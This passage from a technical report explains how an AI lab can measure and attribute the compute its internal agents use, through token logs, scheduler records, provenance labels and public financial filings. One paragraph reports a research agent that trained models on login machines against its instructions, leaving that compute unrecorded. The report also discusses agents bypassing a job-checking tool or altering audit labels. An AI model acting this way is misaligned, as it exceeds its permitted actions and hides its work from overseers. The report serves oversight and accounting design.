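DeepSeek's combined rate was 17.8 million tokens per GPU-hour counting cached input, 10 million excluding it, and 3.9 million counting only output. Applying the highest rate to a log of output tokens would underestimate the chip time by a factor of more than four.

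The FLOP estimate covers the day's 266 billion uncached input tokens and 168 billion output tokens. At 74 billion FLOP each, these 434 billion tokens needed about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP. An H800's peak speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second with the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for most of the work, according to LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025). At that speed, 43,536 GPU-hours could provide 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek's utilisation was therefore about 10%, and an estimate that assumed peak speed would have given only about 4,500 GPU-hours.

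The chips reached about 15% of their peak when reading tokens and about 7% when writing them, not counting attention. Including attention brings the compute to 83 billion FLOP per token and overall utilization to about 12%. The true value may be somewhat higher, because DeepSeek's method of compressing the cache adds arithmetic during writing. Even with a generous allowance for that, most of the chips' theoretical capacity went unused, though DeepSeek had worked hard to make the service efficient.

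Without the node count, an outsider using Denain and Wu's range of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning would get a simple FLOP estimate of between 22,500 and 90,000 GPU-hours. The actual figure lies within that range, but its upper end is four times its lower end, so an outsider could estimate a lab's direct share of 4% as anything from about 2% to 8%.

Using speeds from a benchmark would also give a misleading estimate. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), an independent group ran the model on nodes of eight H100s and reached 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per node, for prompts of 2,000 tokens. At those speeds, DeepSeek's uncached input and output would have taken about 28,000 GPU-hours, a third less than they actually took. A benchmark can run faster because it can keep the chips supplied with similar requests,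 which a public service can't count on receiving.

A lab that ran its agents on H20s and converted those chips to H100-equivalents by peak speed would understate the agents' share of compute. The H20 has plenty of memory but is slow at arithmetic, and LMSYS lists its peak speed as 15% of the H800's. But in LMSYS's tests, a node of H20s generated 5,700 tokens per second, about 26% of the H100 node's rate, even though its prompts were twice as long.

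DeepSeek also moved nodes from serving to research and training at night, when demand fell. The number of serving nodes peaked at 278, well above the average. A lab that does this needs the scheduler's record of what its chips were doing each hour to separate inference from training, because the same chips do both at different times.

### Dividing a shared fleet

Because many requests share the same chips, no meter shows the chip time of a single agent. At DeepSeek, one unit for writing covered 18 nodes, or 144 chips, and each chip held only a few of the experts. A lab can divide the fleet's GPU-hours among users with a formula like this:

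GPU-hours = uncached input ÷ reading rate + output ÷ writing rate

DeepSeek's GPUs for processing input handled about 14.5 million uncached tokens per GPU-hour, if we assume cached tokens took no chip time, and its GPUs for generating output produced 6.7 million. An output token therefore took a little more than twice the chip time of an uncached input token.

At these rates, the forty calls at the start of this section would take about 46 seconds of one chip's time. If the cache failed and the system had to process the whole conversation again at every call, the same 2.4 million tokens would take about ten minutes. Both figures are too low for a real agent with such a long context, since the average output token at DeepSeek had a context of only 4,989 tokens. But the comparison shows how much an agent's chip time depends on the cache, even when the total number of tokens is the same.

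The formula's results for all users should add up to the GPU-hours in the scheduler's records. If they don't, the lab should adjust the rates until they do, which spreads unused time over everyone who used the fleet. If the lab keeps a separate fleet for its own staff, all of that fleet's reserved hours count as internal use, including hours with little or no use.

### Four measures of the same agents

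A lab could report its agents' use in tokens, at API list price (what outside developers pay to use the model), at internal cost, or in chip-hours. To compare these measures, suppose that DeepSeek's own agents had accounted for 100 billion of that day's input tokens, 90 billion of them cached, and 5 billion of the output tokens. These amounts are invented, but everything else comes from DeepSeek's figures.

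The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI* gives R1's list prices at the time as $0.14 per million cached input tokens, $0.55 for uncached input and $2.19 for output. If DeepSeek had charged those prices for every request that day, it would have received $562,027.

| Measure | Agents' use | Whole service | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
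| Tokens | 105 billion | 776 billion | 13.5% |
| API list price | $29,050 | $562,027 | 5.2% |
| Internal cost | $2,880 | $87,072 | 3.3% |
| Chip-hours | 1,440 | 43,536 | 3.3% |

Counting tokens gives agents the highest share because they reread so much cached text. Tokens are easy to count, and an engineer can use them to see whether an agent has become more verbose. But a token from a small model counts the same as one from a model that needs ten times the compute per token.

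List price corrects for some of this, since output and larger models usually cost more. But companies set prices for commercial reasons. R1's output tokens cost four times as much as its uncached input tokens but took only about twice the chip time. The same work on the same chips can also have several prices. DeepSeek charged much less for V3 than for R1, which has the same underlying design, and gave discounts at night. Anthropic charges half price for batch requests, which don't need an immediate answer.

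The level of the price is also a poor guide to cost. At R1's full prices, the day's inference would have sold for about 6.5 times what the chips cost to rent. DeepSeek's actual revenue was much lower, partly because its website and app were free. If DeepSeek had valued its agents' work at list price, it would have reported $29,050 for work that cost it $2,880.

Internal cost is better, and here it matches chip-hours exactly because every chip has the same $2 rent. The two would differ if the agents ran on newer, more expensive chips than the customers did, or if finance staff divided shared costs by headcount. A contract with a minimum payment can also make an extra hour look free in the accounts, even though that hour takes a chip away from other work.

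Chip-hours are the best measure for the direct share because the lab can add them to the hours it used for training and experiments. But the figure depends on how the lab converts tokens to chip-hours, so the lab should publish its method. If cached input took as much chip time as new input, the agents in the table would have used 8.7% of the service's chip-hours instead of 3.3%. The true share is between the two, probably closer to 3.3%, because caches are designed to avoid repeated processing.

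Even that percentage is only a share of one inference service, whereas the direct share covers all the lab's compute.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures on agent use inside a lab. Its August figure for the median researcher, ranked by agent use, is more than $600 of inference a day at API prices. The 90th-percentile figure, from its September report, is more than $7,000 a day. These figures count everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build its infrastructure. OpenAI says the data cover "most, but not all, usage" because its tools and systems change quickly.

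API prices could be far above what the inference cost the company, though news reports have sometimes treated the dollar figures as money spent. Fortune (2026), for example, described the $600 as "computing costs". If OpenAI's prices had the same relation to cost as R1's full prices, $600 would correspond to about $93 of chip rental, or 46 GPU-hours at $2 each. If its prices only covered the rental, $600 would correspond to 300 GPU-hours. The September figures aren't enough to tell where the true number lies between these two, or whether it lies outside them.

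The median and the 90th percentile set a minimum for the total, but they can't give the total itself because a few very heavy users can account for a large part of it. If 10% of researchers used at least $7,000 a day and another 40% used at least $600, the average across all researchers was at least $940. It could have been several times that if the heaviest users used far more than $7,000.

In October, the median was $2,400 and the 90th percentile was $23,000, according to OpenAI's November update. The same calculation puts the October average at no less than $3,260. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the September median and 90th percentile as $1,500 and $11,000. Emberson notes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that this growth is in usage valued at API prices. Some of it could come from researchers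 switching to a more expensive model, in which case chip-hours would grow at a different rate.

OpenAI's other main measure is time. An agent-workday, the unit used in its August ratio of 3.1 to one, is eight hours of agent runtime, so ten agents running for 48 minutes each add up to one agent-workday. Total agent runtime was lower than total human working time until June.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports November runtime as 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the level in May. The August figure of 3.1 has a different denominator. Agents can run on weekends, when people usually don't work. If researchers worked five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day would be about 8 per human workday, so comparing 5.7 directly with 3.1 would understate the growth since August.

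An agent's runtime is a poor guide to how much compute it uses, because agents can read and write very different amounts in the same eight hours. DeepSeek's models wrote 20 to 22 tokens per second for each request. An agent that wrote at that speed for eight hours without stopping would produce about 600,000 tokens, and the writing would take only five or six minutes of one GPU's time. If it instead read 100,000 new tokens every minute, the reading would take about 3.3 GPU-hours. OpenAI's models and chips are different, but the compute its agents use per hour must vary in the same way.

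None of these figures is a share of compute. Converting the dollar amounts would require OpenAI's cost per request and the total across all researchers, and converting the agent-workdays would require the chip time used per hour of agent work. Both measures omit agents that work for the rest of the company, which belong in the direct share. Calculating the share would also require the total compute OpenAI used that month for training, experiments and customers.

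## Tracing experiments to the agents that launched them

Token logs leave out the compute used by experiments that agents launch. To measure that compute, a lab has to start from its cluster scheduler's records and work out which jobs came from agents. The records show how many chip-hours each job held, but they are a poor source for who decided to run it.

### What a scheduler records

Slurm is a free scheduler that many research clusters use. SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual for Slurm's accounting command, lists more than 100 fields for each job. The most useful fields for tracing a job to the agent that launched it appear below, with invented values for a job that ran on 64 GPUs for ten hours.

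| Slurm field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | The login that ran the job | The researcher's name |
| Account | The team or budget that the job counts against | Training research |
| JobName | A name, usually chosen by the submitter | recipe-test |
| AllocTRES | The chips and other resources allocated | 64 GPUs |
| Submit, Start, End | When the job joined the queue, began and stopped | 08:40, 09:00, 19:00 |
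| State, ExitCode | How the job ended | Completed, 0 |
| SubmitLine | The full command that submitted the job | The command and its options |
| Comment, Extra, WCKey | Free text for the lab's own labels | Blank |

Slurm saves a job's Comment and Extra fields, its script, and its environment (the settings it inherits when it starts) only if an administrator turns on the options to do so. A lab that leaves these options off can't recover the information later.

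Many other clusters run on Kubernetes, which manages programs in groups of containers called pods. Kueue, a queue for Kubernetes jobs, creates a record for each job, which is described in its documentation page *Workload*. The record lists the number of pods and the resources each pod requests, so a job with 8 pods of 8 GPUs each requests 64 GPUs. The documentation's example includes a queue and a namespace (a division of the cluster), both named after a team, but no person's name.

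Kueue doesn't copy a job's own labels into this record by default. An administrator has to list the labels and annotations to copy, and Kueue's example is an annotation for a cost centre. If a job lacks a listed annotation, Kueue creates the record without it and never adds it later, so a lab that wants complete labels has to reject unlabelled jobs at submission.

A Kueue record is mainly a request for capacity, so the lab would probably take start and end times from the pods. Kueue's *Labels and Annotations* explains that each pod carries the name of the queue that admitted it, so the lab can add up the resources each queue actually used.

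### From job records to chip-hours

For each job, the calculation is:

GPU-hours = GPUs allocated × (end time − start time)

The lab then adds up the results for each category in its ledger. Two of Slurm's default settings can distort these totals.

Slurm reports a job's full start and end times even if they fall outside the period being queried. Suppose a run on 1,000 GPUs lasts 30 days, 11 in June and 19 in July. It uses 264,000 GPU-hours in June and 456,000 in July. If the lab adds up full running times for both months, it counts all 720,000 GPU-hours in each month. Slurm has an option that cuts the times off at the start and end of the period.

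Slurm also shows only the latest record when it has requeued a job several times. If a run crashes after six days, crashes again after nine more and then finishes in five, the default report contains only the last five days. The lab has to request duplicate records to see all 20 days.

The lab needs to know each job's purpose to sort the hours into categories. Studies of clusters without purpose labels have used other information about the jobs. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of a university GPU cluster, inferred each job's department from the groups its user belonged to. At a lab, a user's team would be weaker evidence of a job's purpose, because someone on the evaluation team may also train models. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) sorted jobs by the division that ran them and by details such as the job's name, and still had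 a category for jobs it couldn't classify.

### Why allocated time overstates useful work

A job can hold a GPU without using it. In one job from the 2024 study, which tested a model with 7 billion parameters on programming problems, loading the model and preparing the data took 29.5% of the time. Checking whether the model's programs worked took another 19%, during which the GPU was idle. The model was generating answers for only about half of the time the scheduler recorded.

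The gap between allocated and useful time is usually largest for small jobs. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) analysed a cluster of 800 H100s on which one project developed Japanese medical language models between December 2024 and March 2025. The median job on 17 to 32 nodes, each with eight GPUs, kept its GPUs busy 98.4% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the median single-node job. Small jobs included preparing data and testing models, which often depended on CPUs or storage. If agents launch mostly small tests, allocated time will overstate their useful work more than it does for the people who launch large runs.

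The usual GPU utilisation figure mostly shows whether a chip is doing something, not how much. In the 2024 study, median utilisation was 97% on one cluster and 99% on the other, but the chips' processing units were typically at only about 40% of their possible activity. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), which breaks down how jobs on an academic AI cluster used their GPU time, cautions that the cluster's overall utilisation doesn't represent industry fleets.

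Counting only completed jobs to correct for waste would discard most of a lab's research. Cancelled jobs accounted for 73.5% of the GPU time that Konishi and colleagues recorded. People often set a run's maximum length too high on purpose, watch its progress and stop it when the model has learned enough. Failed jobs made up 16.9% of all jobs but only 0.3% of GPU time, because most failed soon after they started.

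The allocated hours still belong in the broad share, but publishing average utilisation separately for agents' jobs and people's jobs would let readers see whether agents reserve more than they need.

### Job counts and chip-hours

Counting jobs is much easier than adding up their chip-hours, but the two measures can give opposite impressions. The 2024 study covered two clusters, Seren and Kalos, that Shanghai AI Laboratory used to develop language models from March to August 2023. Newer data from Konishi and colleagues show a similar pattern.

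| Cluster and type of job | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Kalos, pre-training | 3.2% | 94.0% |
| Kalos, evaluation | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Seren, pre-training | 0.9% | 69.5% |
| SAKURAONE, 17 or more nodes | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| SAKURAONE, one node | 76.9% | 1.8% |

On Kalos, the average pre-training job used about 3,400 times as much GPU time as the average evaluation job. If agents had launched every evaluation and nothing else, they would have launched 93% of the jobs and used less than 1% of the GPU time. If they had launched only the pre-training jobs, they would have launched a small share of the jobs and used most of the GPU time.

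These percentages don't describe a frontier lab today. The Kalos data are from 2023 and exclude serving, which ran on a separate cluster. SAKURAONE ran a single project, which further trained existing models. A lab that runs many medium-sized experiments would probably spread its chip time more evenly across jobs. But both studies found that a few large jobs used most of the chip time, and Konishi and colleagues note that earlier studies of other large clusters found the same.

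The number of jobs also depends on how the submitter divides the work. Slurm lets users submit many similar jobs together as an array, which it shows as a group unless someone asks to see each task. An agent's test of 200 settings may therefore appear as one submission or as 200 jobs. One feared case described in a talk at HTC26 (2026), a meeting on high-throughput computing, was an agent that submits 10,000 separate jobs because a user told it to "run at scale". Submitting the same work as one array would reduce the number of submissions from 10,000 to one without changing the GPU-hours.

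### Agents that use a researcher's login

Finding out which jobs came from agents is harder. On many clusters, an agent submits jobs with its user's credentials, so Slurm's User field contains the same name whether the user or the agent submitted the job.

Some systems run agents under their users' identities by design. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes software for scientific computing in which every agent runs with its user's identity and has no permissions that the user lacks. The scheduler and the audit trail treat the agent's jobs as the user's. LUMI's *AI agent guide*, for users of a European supercomputer, warns that an agent's commands run under the user's personal account and says that the user is responsible for them. This arrangement keeps a person answerable for every job and stops the agent from gaining extra access, but the job records can't be used to distinguish the agent's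 jobs from the user's own.

On Harvard University's research cluster, agents' processes also run with the account holder's privileges, according to Harvard FASRC's *AI Agents on the FASRC Clusters*. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) therefore had to infer which activity on that cluster came from agents. Its data cover 7 July to 1 August 2026, when 1,611 users submitted about 7.1 million jobs that used 724,120 GPU-hours.

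The study monitored programs on the login nodes, the machines from which users submit jobs. Every program has a parent program that started it, so the monitoring software could trace each chain of parents upwards. If the chain led to a known agent tool, such as Claude Code, the study labelled the activity as the agent's. If it led to a person's terminal and included no known agent, the study labelled the activity as human. It excluded all other activity. A minority of users had agents, but those agents accounted for a substantial share of the jobs and compute.

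This method works without cooperation from the agents, but it has gaps. If a user starts an unfamiliar agent from a terminal, its jobs will look as if a person submitted them. When a job submits further jobs from a compute node, those submissions don't pass through a login node, so the monitoring could miss them. A frontier lab controls the software its agents use, so it could record the origin of each job directly.

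### Ways to identify agent-launched jobs

The most direct way to trace experiments to agents is to give agents their own identities, so that the scheduler records "training-agent" as the user instead of the researcher's name. A separate budget account would have a similar effect. *TSAgent* (2026) describes an agent for chemistry simulations that takes the Slurm account for its jobs from a setting outside the submission script. A lab could use a setting like that to run agents' jobs under a reserved account without changing the script, then add up the account's GPU-hours.

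The lab would still need to know whom each agent was working for. Anthropic has run tens of thousands of agents at once, so creating a permanent login for each would be cumbersome. One agent identity per team would be enough if every job were also labeled with the number of the session that launched it.

A session number links the scheduler's record to the agent's log. The program that starts the agent creates the number and attaches it to every job, in Slurm's Comment field or in a Kueue annotation. Anyone who finds a job that used a lot of compute can then look up the conversation that led to it, which should include the researcher's instructions and the agent's reasons.

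An agent's output should also identify the jobs it launched. TSAgent includes the job number that Slurm returns in its own output. *Descriptive Dispatch of Computational Work* (2026) requires an agent to return a receipt with a valid job number and the agent's reasoning. Its evaluation also checks the queue and the agent's actions for extra jobs. A lab could check for extra jobs by matching receipts with scheduler records and seeking an explanation for any job from an agent's account that has no receipt.

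Slurm's ordinary job numbers aren't ideal for tracing experiments, because Slurm starts the count again after it reaches its maximum. Slurm also gives each run of a job a unique identifier called a SLUID, which changes whenever the job restarts. A lab should therefore store the SLUID of every run and assign its own number to the whole experiment.

When one job launches another, the lab also needs a record linking the two. A training job may start an evaluation every few hours, long after the agent's session has ended. Slurm's accounting fields don't include a parent job, and the job identifier in a Kueue record links it only to the job it represents, so the lab would have to pass the original job's number to each new job. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends a standard way of recording where data came from so that it also links an agent's prompts, responses and decisions to the tasks in a workflow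 and their results. With links like these, a lab can group a training run and its evaluations as one experiment and find out who started it.

These labels are useful only if agents can't omit or change them. The lab could route every submission through a service that checks the session, adds the labels and signs the record. The signature is a code computed from the record with a secret key, so checking it shows whether the record has changed since it was signed. The service would have to keep the key from agents. Slurm also has comment fields that only administrators can change, which would be a better place for the labels than the ordinary Comment field.

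The service also has to be the only way to submit a job. *ASCEND* (2026) describes a tool that checks agents' job requests before they reach Slurm. In tests it rejected 29 of 30 requests and held the other one, but using it was optional. In the paper's own research example, the jobs were submitted with Slurm's standard command, which bypassed the tool.

Written instructions don't reliably keep an agent's training runs in the scheduler's records. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that edited code, submitted training jobs and read the results. Its instructions prohibited it from training models on the login machines, but it once did. The researchers then added a script that rejected training commands outside a job managed by Slurm, the scheduler. If the agent had trained more models on the login machines, Slurm would have had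 no record of that compute.

A lab could use a classifier on older jobs without labels, as Chan and colleagues suggest for sorting compute into categories. The classifier would be limited by the data available. *OmniPilot* (2026) searched the records of 500,000 jobs on a university cluster for those that ran vLLM, a common program for serving language models. It could identify only 903, because the scheduler's database didn't record which model a job ran. The study didn't search the job scripts, since that would have raised privacy concerns.

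A lab may be freer to examine its own scripts, but they would be weak evidence of who launched a job. Agents now write much of the code at some labs, so a researcher may have manually submitted a script written in an agent's style. A match between an agent's submission command and a job that reached the scheduler a second later would be much stronger evidence.

The lab should also test the classifier on jobs whose origin it knows, because errors can easily inflate a small share. Suppose agents launched 10% of a lab's GPU-hours, and the classifier correctly labels 90% of that compute but also labels 5% of people's compute as agent-launched. The lab would then measure the agents' share as 13.5%. Mislabeling a single large run could cause a much bigger error.

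### Who proposed, approved and submitted the run

Even perfect records of who submitted each job wouldn't show who decided to run the experiment. Four cases show why.

If a researcher chooses the model, data and settings, then asks an agent to start the job, a separate agent identity correctly shows who submitted it. But the agent would also appear to have planned the experiment, unless someone reads the session log.

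**A person approves an agent's proposal.** The agent suggests a different way to mix the training data, and the researcher agrees. The resulting job may look identical to the one in the first case, so a classifier that reads only job scripts can't tell them apart. The session log distinguishes them if it contains both the proposal and the researcher's reply. If she copies the agent's command and submits it herself, the scheduler will record the job as human even though the agent designed the experiment.

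Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find the best learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step of training. The agent starts a sweep of 200 runs, choosing a combination of settings for each. A session number groups all 200 jobs, whether the agent submits them separately or as an array. But the researcher's request may not count as approval for so many runs. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* policy bars agents from submitting jobs unless the user explicitly approves them. At a lab, a researcher could give that approval by setting a limit, such as 1,000 GPU-hours, before the sweep begins.

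**An agent restarts a researcher's failed run.** Suppose a large run crashes and an agent restarts it from the last saved copy of the model. The job normally keeps the researcher's name if the agent puts it back in the queue, but if the agent submits a new job to continue the run, the new record will contain the agent's identity. The broad share would therefore depend on how the agent restarted the run, even though the work is the same.

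The team in the 2024 study built a system that diagnosed failures using a language model and fixed rules, then restarted training automatically. Counting everything after a restart as agent-launched would wrongly credit that system with launching the lab's largest experiments.

A lab can handle all four cases by recording three names for each experiment:

- The proposer chose what to test and the main settings.
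- The approver saw the planned work or set a limit on its compute before it started. If nobody did, the lab should record "none".
- The submitter gave the command that sent the job to the scheduler.

Restarts and automatic follow-up jobs keep the names from the original run. If someone changes what the run is testing, it becomes a new experiment with new names. The lab should also record who restarted a run, separately from who submitted it.

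The next table applies this rule to invented examples of the four cases. The failed run used 512 GPUs for two days before it crashed and eight more days after the agent restarted it.

| Case | Proposer | Approver | Submitter | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person specifies, agent submits | Person | Person | Agent | 640 |
| Person approves agent's proposal | Agent | Person | Agent | 1,280 |
| Agent starts 200 runs within a limit | Agent | Person | Agent | 800 |
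| Agent restarts a human run | Person | Person | Person | 122,880 |

Jobs submitted by agents used 2,720 of the 125,600 GPU-hours, or 2.2%, and work proposed by agents used 1.7%. If the lab had credited the agent with the eight days after the restart, the agents' share would have been 80%. Agents submitted 202 of the 204 jobs, counting the restart as a separate job, so their share by job count was 99%.

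For the broad share, agent-launched compute is the total compute used by jobs that an agent submitted. The proposer's name is more informative about automation because it distinguishes an agent that decides what to test from one that carries out instructions. It also gives a lab most of the information it would need to report experiments by who designed them, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes. The approver's name is useful for oversight, but an approval doesn't show how carefully the person read the request.

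Who proposed an experiment will sometimes be debatable, since ideas often come out of a long conversation between a researcher and an agent. The lab could allow "both" as an answer and publish how much compute those experiments used. That would be more accurate than attributing every experiment to either the researcher or the agent alone.

### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration*, includes two measurements that depend on records of experiments. One is the number of experiments per active experimenter, which OpenAI has tracked since January 2025. It rose through 2026 and reached its highest level in August. OpenAI says the increase correlates with greater use of Codex, but adds that its available compute also grew significantly.

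The series doesn't identify which experiments agents launched. The number of experiments could rise because agents write code faster, because agents submit jobs themselves, or because there are more chips. The series also counts experiments rather than GPU-hours, so growth could come mainly from short tests.

Giving agents their own identities could also disrupt the series, even if the lab ran the same experiments. Suppose 100 researchers are responsible for 1,000 experiments, or ten each, and agents submitted 400 of them. If the lab moved those 400 to agent accounts and excluded them, the average would fall to six. If it instead included them and counted 20 agent accounts as experimenters, the average would be 8.3.

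The other measurement is of GPU allocation by model class before and after the August restrictions on Astra. Astra's allocation fell by 59.2%. The other classes' allocation rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of Astra's fall, so the total for the analysed reinforcement learning workloads hardly changed.

OpenAI gave only percentages, but these allow an estimate of how it had divided the chips. For every 100 GPUs that Astra-class models had before the restriction, they lost 59.2. The other classes gained about 85% of that, or 50.3. Since this was a 17.2% increase, the other classes must have started with about 293. Astra's share of the analysed workloads therefore fell from about 25% to 11%, while the total fell by only about 2%.

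The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats this result as a measurement of what a safety restriction achieved at a company that wanted it to work. For tracing experiments, it matters more that OpenAI could sort GPU allocation by model within specific weeks and sort some runs by purpose. OpenAI says most of the GPU allocation for Astra-class reinforcement learning experiments between 20 July and 6 August went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements.

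The allocation series doesn't identify agent-launched runs either. It classifies experiments by the model they use, so if an agent running on Astra launched an experiment on a smaller model, it would count under the other classes. The share of these runs submitted by agents could go from none one week to all the next without changing the series, as long as the split between models stayed the same.

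## What outsiders can estimate from published figures

Labs keep their token logs and scheduler records private, so outsiders have to work from company accounts, estimates by groups such as Epoch AI, and the few usage figures that labs publish. None of these sources gives the direct share, but they do set an upper bound on it.

### Anthropic's accounts

The fullest public accounts are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October because it plans to sell shares to the public. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) updated it a week later.

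Any internal use of Claude falls under R&D in these accounts. Anthropic's other main costs, according to Tom's Hardware, are cost of revenue, which is inference for paying customers, and sales and marketing, which includes the cut cloud companies take for reselling Claude. All three include compute. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that Anthropic books model development under R&D, so the agents that help build new models should be there too.

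From these costs, Tom's Hardware estimated how the company's compute spending divides. The percentages in the last row follow from its figures.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
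| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Training, research and internal use as a share of all compute | 52% | 66% |

The $5.93 billion, or 66% of Anthropic's compute in those six months, includes what internal agents used. It also covers model training and experiments, so the agents' share must be far below 66%, but the accounts don't show how far.

The 66% ceiling is approximate because it assumes that free access cost the full $640 million. If free access had cost nothing, $6.57 billion would be left for training, research and internal use, and the ceiling would be 73%. Tom's Hardware says that serving customers took 27% of compute "at most", so some of the $2.38 billion may have paid for things other than compute. If so, the ceiling would be higher still.

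This figure also depends on what the total includes. If partner-hosted inference still takes about 10% of Anthropic's compute, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, excluding it from the total raises the figure from 66% to 74%.

The rise from 52% to 66% in a year is weak evidence that agents used a larger share. Customers' share fell, but the freed compute could have gone to a training run, experiments or agents.

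The accounts are more useful for Metric 13, the share of R&D spending that goes to compute. OnlyCFO calculated that moving half of Anthropic's R&D into cost of revenue would have cut its gross margin for the half-year to about 55.5%. That figure implies R&D spending of about $9.7 billion, of which at least 61% was compute.

### Why the third quarter is harder to read

Anthropic's compute costs are growing so fast that an estimate of its agents' share has to use agent costs and total costs from the same months. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investor research firm Sacra, puts compute and infrastructure expense at $9.863 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. It also gives revenue per dollar of compute for the second quarter, which implies expenses of about $3.4 billion in the first quarter and $5.6 billion in the second. If Anthropic's agents had cost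 a steady $200 million a quarter, their share would have fallen from 5.9% to 3.6% and then to 2.0%, even if they were doing the same work.

Anthropic's total compute spending will probably keep growing. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of the company's commitments, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure, come due in the 12 months after September. At the third quarter's pace, a year of compute would cost about $39 billion. If compute expense in those 12 months roughly matches the payments due, spending on agents would have to rise by about 77% to keep the same share.

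Spending also became a worse measure of chip capacity in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about half of the quarter's compute spending, $5.0 billion, came under short-term commitments. Anthropic told investors that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic didn't say how much more.

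If short-term chips cost twice as much per hour as long-term ones, they would make up 51% of the spending but only 34% of the chip-hours. Agents that accounted for 4% of the spending would then have used 5.4% of the chip-hours if they ran only on long-term chips, and 2.7% if they ran only on short-term ones. An outsider has no good reason to prefer either figure, because Anthropic runs its capacity as a single pool and allocates it where it is most productive, as CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that the company expects to use more short-term compute in the near term, so this uncertainty is likely to grow.

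### Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI

OpenAI hasn't filed public accounts like Anthropic's. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited figures for 2025 public and that the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion that year and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, but those payments don't show what the chips were used for.

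Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute, including training, and $2 billion on inference in 2024. For 2025, it estimated a nearly even split. If OpenAI's internal agents count as research, these estimates imply that they accounted for at most about 71% of this spending in 2024 and 50% in 2025. If OpenAI counts its agents as inference, their usage is grouped with customers' usage, and the research share isn't a ceiling.

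Subtracting final training runs, which can't include agents' inference, doesn't lower the ceiling on agents' share of compute by much. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs made up less than half of research compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai. That leaves more than half of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, so the ceiling for that year stays above 36%.

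Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently the chips ran, so their estimates of a final run's cost are uncertain, by a factor of up to four for reinforcement learning. Their conclusion that final runs are a minority is less sensitive to errors of that size than an exact percentage would be. For example, if the best estimate for a lab were 15% of research compute, the true figure could be three times as high and still be less than half.

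Subtraction can't narrow the estimate any further, because nobody outside the labs knows what experiments cost. A better approach is to estimate the agents' compute use directly and divide it by the lab's total.

### An estimate from OpenAI's spending percentiles

Outsiders can estimate the share of OpenAI's compute that goes to its own agents from the company's figures for inference by its researchers, valued at API list prices. In August, the median researcher used $600 a day and the 90th percentile was $7,000, so the average was at least $940 (0.4 × $600 + 0.1 × $7,000). Over 250 workdays, that is at least $235,000 per researcher, or $235 million for every 1,000 researchers. If OpenAI's compute costs $50 billion a year, the agents of 1,000 researchers would use about 0.5% of it at list price.

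The $50 billion is an assumption, though a reasonable one given Anthropic's third-quarter spending rate of $39 billion a year. A $40 billion budget would give 0.6%. The number of researchers matters more, since assuming 2,000 of them would double every percentage given here. Counting 365 days instead of 250 would raise the 0.5% to 0.7%.

The largest uncertainty is how use varies among researchers. Even if nobody used more than $7,000 a day, the average could be as high as $3,800, with half the researchers at $600 and the other half at $7,000. The percentiles set no limit on use above $7,000. If ten researchers out of 1,000 each ran large groups of agents at $1 million a day, they would add $10,000 to the average.

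One way to fill the gap is to assume that use follows a lognormal distribution, in which most values are modest and a few are very large, as with income. The lognormal curve that fits the August percentiles has an average of about $3,770 a day, four times the minimum. OpenAI has published nothing showing that its researchers' use follows this curve, but it is a more realistic guess than assuming that everyone in the top tenth uses the same amount.

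List prices also differ from costs. The last column below assumes that OpenAI's list prices are 6.5 times its costs, the same ratio as for DeepSeek's R1 at full price. All four rows assume 1,000 researchers, 250 workdays and $50 billion of compute a year.

| Average use per researcher per day | Total for a year | Share if cost equals list price | Share if list price is 6.5 times cost |
|---|---|---|---|
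| August, minimum: $940 | $235 million | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| August, lognormal: $3,770 | $943 million | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| October, minimum: $3,260 | $815 million | 1.6% | 0.25% |
| October, lognormal: $11,400 | $2.85 billion | 5.7% | 0.9% |

The average researcher's use is therefore at least $940 at list price, but the true direct share could be above or below 0.5%. It could be lower if OpenAI's costs are well below its prices, or higher because the figures leave out some of the researchers' use and all use outside the research organisation.

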